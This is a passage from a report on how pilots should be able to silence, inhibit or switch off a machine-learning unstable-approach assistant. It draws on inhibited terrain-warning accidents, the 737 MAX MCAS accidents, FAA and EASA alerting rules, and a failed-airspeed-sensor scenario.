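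Leaving the system on would not have been a good remedy either. If alerts sound throughout a safe low-level flight, the pilot can't tell which one is for a mountain ahead. At Mount Salak, by contrast, the only warnings in the official account of the flight's final minutes were correct and came in time. That accident is therefore stronger evidence than the Alaskan ones that an off switch can do harm, though the Alaskan accidents better show why pilots use one.

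The Togiak flight also shows that an override can stay in place after the reason for it has gone. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft had been flying between 500 and 700 feet above the ground. In the last four minutes, it climbed as it approached a ridge, probably in cloud. Inhibiting the alerts had made sense while the pilots could see the ground, but not once they lost sight of it. No one knows whether they forgot the switch or left the alerts off on purpose. The NTSB recommended that inhibited alerts should not stay off indefinitely if the pilot does nothing. It also called on operators to address the complacency that routine inhibiting can cause, and to set procedures for when pilots should switch the alerts off and on. Hageland had given its pilots no formal guidance on this.

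After the Ketchikan crash, the board also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find a way to give effective terrain warnings at low altitude with fewer nuisance alerts. The FAA referred the problem to a joint committee on general aviation, according to Informa Markets' *Technical improvements are being developed for low-altitude, low-visibility flight*. In July 2018, another floatplane crashed near Ketchikan with its terrain warning inhibited, the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018).

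Large airliners have inhibit switches for terrain warnings too, with much better results. Miller and colleagues cite a 2006 report that no passenger of a large US commercial aircraft had died in this type of accident in the United States since 1974, when ground proximity warnings became mandatory. Improvements in navigation and training probably also helped. Still, the record suggests that a switch does little harm if pilots seldom have a reason to use it. Airliner pilots seldom do, because they spend little time close to the ground except near airports.

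An unstable-approach assistant could end up in either position. Suppose its limits left out an airline's exceptions, such as stabilising the speed later when air traffic control requires it. It would then alert crews during permitted flying, as the terrain warnings did in Alaska, and they would have the same reason to switch it off. The airline would do better to correct the limits than to rely on the switch or forbid its use.

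### The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that moved the controls

Pilots have a much stronger claim to an override when a system moves the controls. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose.

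MCAS responded to false data from a failed sensor in two accidents, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The first killed all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which assisted the investigation. Miller and colleagues report that Boeing's initial pilot training manual did not describe MCAS. After the first accident, Boeing issued a procedure for a failed sensor, but the Ethiopian crew could not regain control. The revised system requires both sensors to work and lets pilots override it, and they receive extensive training on it.

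The arguments against letting pilots switch off an assistant are much weaker for MCAS. A crew who doubt an assistant's prediction of instability can ignore it and keep flying, but a crew who think MCAS is wrong have to stop it, because it moves the stabiliser whether or not they agree. Switching MCAS off also removes the cause of the danger, whereas switching off an assistant only removes information about it.

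Some systems fall between the two. A side stick can push against the pilot's hand, but the pilot still decides where it goes. Van Baelen holds that pilots should always be able to overrule such forces. A pilot who is strong enough to push through them can do this without an off switch.

The Ethiopian accident also shows that a procedure for stopping the automation helps only if the crew recognise what is happening and complete the procedure in time to recover the aircraft.

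## How should an override work, and what do the rules require?

US and European rules require that crews be able to silence an alert that results from a failure, but they do not require a switch that turns off a whole assistant. The required control only has to stop the sound or flashing, and the cockpit must show when it is in use. A mute button and an inhibit for one type of alert could deal with most of the problems that made SafeTeam's respondents want a general override, while leaving the rest of the assistant working. Nobody has compared these narrower controls with a general override in tests with pilots, so the case for them rests on the rules, existing cockpits and what each control would remove.

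### From acknowledging an alert to switching the assistant off

Pilots could silence an assistant to different degrees. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can meet the US alerting rule, distinguishes between suppressing, which acts on an alert that is already present, and inhibiting, which prevents an alert from appearing. The table applies these terms to an unstable-approach assistant.

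| Function | What the crew lose | What remains | How they see the state | When it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The sound and flashing of one alert | The message and all later alerts | The message stays but stops flashing | At the next alert |
| Mute | All the assistant's sounds | All its visual messages | "Muted" in front of both pilots | Automatically, after a short time |
| Inhibit one alert type | Every alert of that type, seen or heard | All other alerts | A label naming the inhibited type | After landing |
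| Standby for this approach | All alerts on this approach | Recording for later analysis | "Standby" | At the start of the next approach |
| Fully off | All alerts until a pilot acts | The aircraft's other warning systems | "Off" | When a pilot switches it on |

The circular covers acknowledging, silencing and inhibiting alerts. Standby and the full override come from SafeTeam's list of requirements. According to the FAA, silenced sounds should normally re-arm automatically, and manual re-arming is acceptable only if a clear sign in the pilot's forward field of view shows that the sounds are off. The circular sets no time limit for a manual inhibit, so the return times for inhibits, standby and the full override are suggestions.

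A mute button goes further than acknowledging an alert because it also silences later alerts. Warnings and cautions have to reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. A caution that appears while the assistant is muted reaches them through sight alone, and they may miss it if they are looking outside for the runway, which is a good reason to keep the mute short.

The two-senses requirement also affects the design of the assistant. Some of SafeTeam's workshop participants wanted a purely visual display, and the simulator trial in Munich used only amber text. Purely visual messages could count as advisories, which need to alert pilots through only one sense, but not as cautions. An assistant limited to silent advisories would not need a mute button, although pilots could more easily miss its messages.

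### What the alerting rules require

The US rule on alerts in large aeroplanes took effect in January 2011, and its text is in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). The European counterpart, CS 25.1322, has almost the same wording and follows a neighbouring rule in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*. Neither text exempts alerts that come from machine learning.

Both rules require manufacturers to let the crew suppress the "attention-getting" part of an alert, such as a voice or a flashing light, in two situations.

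| | Any warning or caution | An alert caused by a failure of the alerting function |
|---|---|---|
| **When suppression must be possible** | At each occurrence, unless the alert has to be continuous | When the alert interferes with the crew's ability to fly safely |
| **Access to the control** | Pressing a lighted switch is acceptable | Not open to inadvertent or "habitual reflexive" use |
| **What the crew must see** | The message stays, or the crew can recall it | A clear and unmistakable sign that suppression is active |

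The restriction on reflexive use makes sense because a false alert can sound exactly like a correct one. A pilot who has silenced many harmless alerts with the same movement may silence the next one before thinking about it. The rules do not prescribe how to prevent this, so designers could cover the switch, place it on a separate panel or require two steps. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the primary means of suppressing a false alert. Pulling a breaker may also cut power to other functions, and the crew gets no message about what they have lost.

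The sign also informs the other pilot, who may not have seen anyone press the switch.

When the FAA proposed the rule, Airbus and Embraer asked whether crews should be able to suppress the whole alert or only its attention-getting part. Embraer also asked whether the control should act on a single alert or on all of them. The FAA answered in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the notice of the final rule, which shares its title with the circular. The agency wanted crews to be able to suppress only the attention-getting part, meaning a continuous sound or flashing light that distracts them. Whether the control covers one alert or all of them depends on the system's design.

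A general override goes beyond what the rule requires, because it removes the message as well as the sound. The rule does not forbid one, but a manufacturer could not cite the rule as the reason for including it.

### Failed alerts, mistaken predictions and unwelcome alerts

In reply to a question from Airbus, EASA said in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2009-12* (2011) that the European rule covers failures of the alerting system and of any related inputs. The rule would therefore cover an airspeed sensor that feeds false data to an assistant.

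If the sensors and software are working but the model misjudges an approach, the resulting alert is closer to a nuisance alert than a false alert under the FAA's definitions, although statisticians would call it a false positive. The FAA defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as one from a system that works as designed but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances.

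This matters because the rules deal with nuisance alerts mainly through design. EASA told Airbus that it presumed manufacturers would have prevented these alerts. EASA and the manufacturer Cessna had earlier objected to similar wording in the US proposal, because nobody can prevent every unnecessary alert. The FAA replied that it intended to make prevention part of the design process.

Any statistical predictor will make some such errors, but the requirement to let crews suppress a failed alert does not cover them. The manufacturer would have to reduce them by choosing better thresholds, limits and alert levels.

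A correct alert can also be unwelcome. The crew can silence it by acknowledging it, but the rules give them no general right to prevent the next one. An exception covers operations that the alerting system does not recognise. The FAA's example is a landing with an unusual flap setting, which would trigger a configuration alert. The crew should be able to inhibit that alert beforehand, and the cockpit should show the inhibit for as long as it lasts.

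The same approach would suit an airline whose manual lets crews stabilise their speed later when air traffic control requires it. A crew told to hold 150 knots could inhibit the speed alert before it sounds, because they know the exception applies. This would be safer than inhibiting the alert after it sounds, when a pilot may be rejecting evidence that they have misjudged the approach. A setting for the exception would be safer still, provided the assistant gave an alert when the speed exceeded the later limit.

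### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The alerting rules predate cockpit assistants based on machine learning. EASA has been developing separate guidance for these assistants in a series of concept papers, which sort AI systems into levels by what they do and how much authority the user keeps. The SafeTeam Consortium reproduces the levels as they stood in 2023.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
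|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Decides or acts, but the user oversees it and can override it | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides or acts, but the user oversees it and can override it | Partial |
| 3A, supervised advanced automation | Decides or acts under supervision | When the system alerts the user |
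| 3B, autonomous AI | Decides or acts without supervision | Not applicable |

The word "overridable" first appears at level 2, where the system makes decisions or takes actions. SafeTeam's assistant is at level 1B, so it takes no actions that a pilot could override. The levels therefore do not specify whether pilots should be able to switch it off.

EASA's concept paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. For a pilot at 1,200 feet, "Airspeed Low" may be suitable detail, while an engineer after the flight could need the model's inputs, probabilities and software version. The definition alone does not require designers to show the algorithm's name on a flight display.

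Under the guidance, developers should also identify the users, their tasks and their expected skills, and document the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Those conditions matter for the override because an assistant with defined limits can often deactivate itself when it is outside them.

These papers are guidance, and the binding rules are not yet finished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A planned second proposal would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, a new version of the concept paper extended the guidance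 to level 3.

Even once these rules are in place, SafeTeam's assistant would need more work before an airline could use it. SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a review led by the UK CAA's advisory arm, concludes that the technology is promising but still in its "discovery phase", with significant gaps in human factors and readiness for certification. The review also questions whether pilots need the assistant, since pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it.

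### Existing inhibit switches

Airliners already let pilots inhibit all or part of a warning system. The SafeTeam Consortium describes a control panel on which pilots can switch off the whole ground proximity warning system or individual modes. Each mode covers a different danger, such as a high rate of descent or a descent below the normal path, so a crew with a reason to switch off one can keep the others.

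Airbus's runway overrun warning, the model for SafeTeam's standby function, works only on final approach and during the landing roll. It covers a single danger, so inhibiting it removes much less protection than switching off all terrain warnings. An unstable-approach assistant also works only for the last few minutes of a flight, so if a pilot switches it off, most of the possible harm comes from leaving it off for later flights.

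SafeTeam's questionnaire summary suggests modelling the override on the ground proximity inhibit buttons. This design would be familiar to pilots, who already associate those buttons with a deliberate decision. But the assistant would need its own button. If it shared one with the terrain warning, a crew silencing a false speed alert would also turn off the terrain warning.

The SafeTeam Consortium would show an override on the ECAM, which suits a message that both pilots need to see. But the pilot flying would notice a short label on the primary flight display more easily. A design could use both, with "Off" on the primary flight display and the details on the ECAM.

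The consortium plans to record every override and withheld alert, so the software would have to keep running even when set to "Off", though the crew would see and hear nothing from it. Safety staff could then check whether the silenced alerts were right, which a count of button presses would not show.

### A failed airspeed sensor below 1,000 feet

Suppose an airliner is at 900 feet on a stable approach at its target speed of 137 knots. The assistant's only airspeed sensor begins to fail. The reading repeatedly drops to 122 knots and recovers, and every ten seconds the assistant announces "Unstable - Airspeed Low". The pilots' displays use other sensors and show the correct speed. Descending at 700 feet per minute, the aircraft would reach the runway in about 77 seconds, so the crew would hear the message eight times.

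The pilots must first check whether the message is true, because low speed near the ground can lead to a stall. They compare both primary flight displays with the standby airspeed indicator. If the three disagree, or the crew are unsure, they should go around and deal with the fault at a safe height. In this case all three show 137 knots.

Acknowledging the alert silences the voice only briefly. Each drop in the reading produces a new alert, so the voice returns ten seconds later. By the eighth time, a pilot may be pressing the switch without listening.

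**With a general override**, one pilot presses a switch that silences the assistant. At 500 feet the wind changes, and the aircraft starts to descend at 1,200 feet per minute, which is outside the limits for a stable approach. The assistant gives no alert, so the crew have to notice the descent rate on their instruments.

**With a mute and a single-parameter inhibit**, one pilot mutes the voice while the crew compares the speeds, then inhibits the airspeed alerts. The inhibit ends the mute, and a label shows that speed alerts are inhibited. When the descent rate rises at 500 feet, the assistant announces "Unstable - Sink Rate", and the crew can go around.

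| After the crew have acted | General override | Mute, then inhibit airspeed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False airspeed alert | Gone | Gone |
| High descent rate, wrong flaps or wrong path | No alert from the assistant | Alert by sight and sound |
| A real loss of airspeed | No alert from the assistant | No alert from the assistant |
| Other protection against low speed | Speed displays, the other pilot, stall warning | The same |
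| Next flight | Off until a pilot notices | All alerts return |

The narrower control takes two actions instead of one, and the crew have to find the right inhibit while they are close to the ground. It also leaves less protection than the table may suggest. In SafeTeam's simulator trial, the aircraft was too fast in seven of the eight unstable approaches, so speed alerts may be the assistant's most useful alerts. The aircraft usually had another fault as well, which the remaining alerts might still detect.

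Inhibiting the speed message also does not fix the predictor. The model combines airspeed with many other inputs, so the false reading would still distort its risk estimate. The crew could get a vague prediction of instability with no parameter to inhibit, or no prediction when they needed one. Inhibiting a single parameter works for the part of the assistant that compares each value with a fixed limit. SafeTeam plans such a monitoring mode from the stabilisation gate onwards. When a pilot inhibits airspeed, the predictor should therefore shut down and display "Prediction unavailable", while monitoring of the other parameters continues.

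The automatic reset probably matters more than the narrower scope. If 4 percent of approaches are unstable, the chance that this approach will develop a second problem is small. But suppose the general override is a switch that stays on until someone turns it off, and nobody notices for a week on an aircraft that makes five landings a day. About 1.4 of the 35 approaches would be unstable, and the crews would have no help from the assistant on any of them.

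If the inhibit resets only after landing, it stays in place for a second approach when the crew go around. That is convenient if the sensor has failed, but harmful if the crew have inhibited a correct alert. The false alerts also return on the next flight if nobody repairs the sensor. The assistant should report the suspected fault to maintenance staff and keep its speed function unavailable, with a visible label, until the sensor passes a check.

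A better design would prevent the problem without the pilot having to act. The assistant could read all three airspeed sources and use the middle value. With readings of 122, 137 and 138 knots, it would use 137 and give no alert. This fails if two sources are wrong in the same way, for example because of ice, so the crew would still need a manual control. For a system with only one sensor, the FAA advises that a sensor failure should cause an alert that tells the crew what they need to know to continue safely.

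### Which design choices have been tested

No published trial of an unstable-approach assistant tested a mute, an inhibit or an override. The table separates choices that the rules require from those based on existing practice or inference.

| Design choice | Basis | Tested on such an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge each warning or caution | Required by the alerting rules | No |
| Protect the control for failed alerts from reflexive use | Required by the alerting rules | No |
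| Show that suppression is active | Required by the alerting rules, but the best position is inferred | No |
| Inhibit one type of alert | Existing terrain-warning panels | No |
| Switch off the whole assistant | Pilots' requests and existing terrain-warning panels | No |
| Reset after landing | Inferred from accidents with inhibited terrain warnings | No |
| Record overrides and withheld alerts | SafeTeam requirement | No |
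| Use the middle of three airspeed readings | Inferred from the failed-sensor scenario | No |

A manufacturer seeking certification would have to fill some of these gaps. The FAA recommends evaluations with pilots of varied backgrounds and experience, covering how the inhibit and suppression functions work and how easily pilots can reach the controls. The failed-sensor scenario could serve as such a test. Some crews would have a general override and others the narrower controls. The trial would need to include some approaches where the airspeed really was low. Otherwise, it would favour whichever control silenced the assistant fastest, and could not show how often crews silenced a correct alert.
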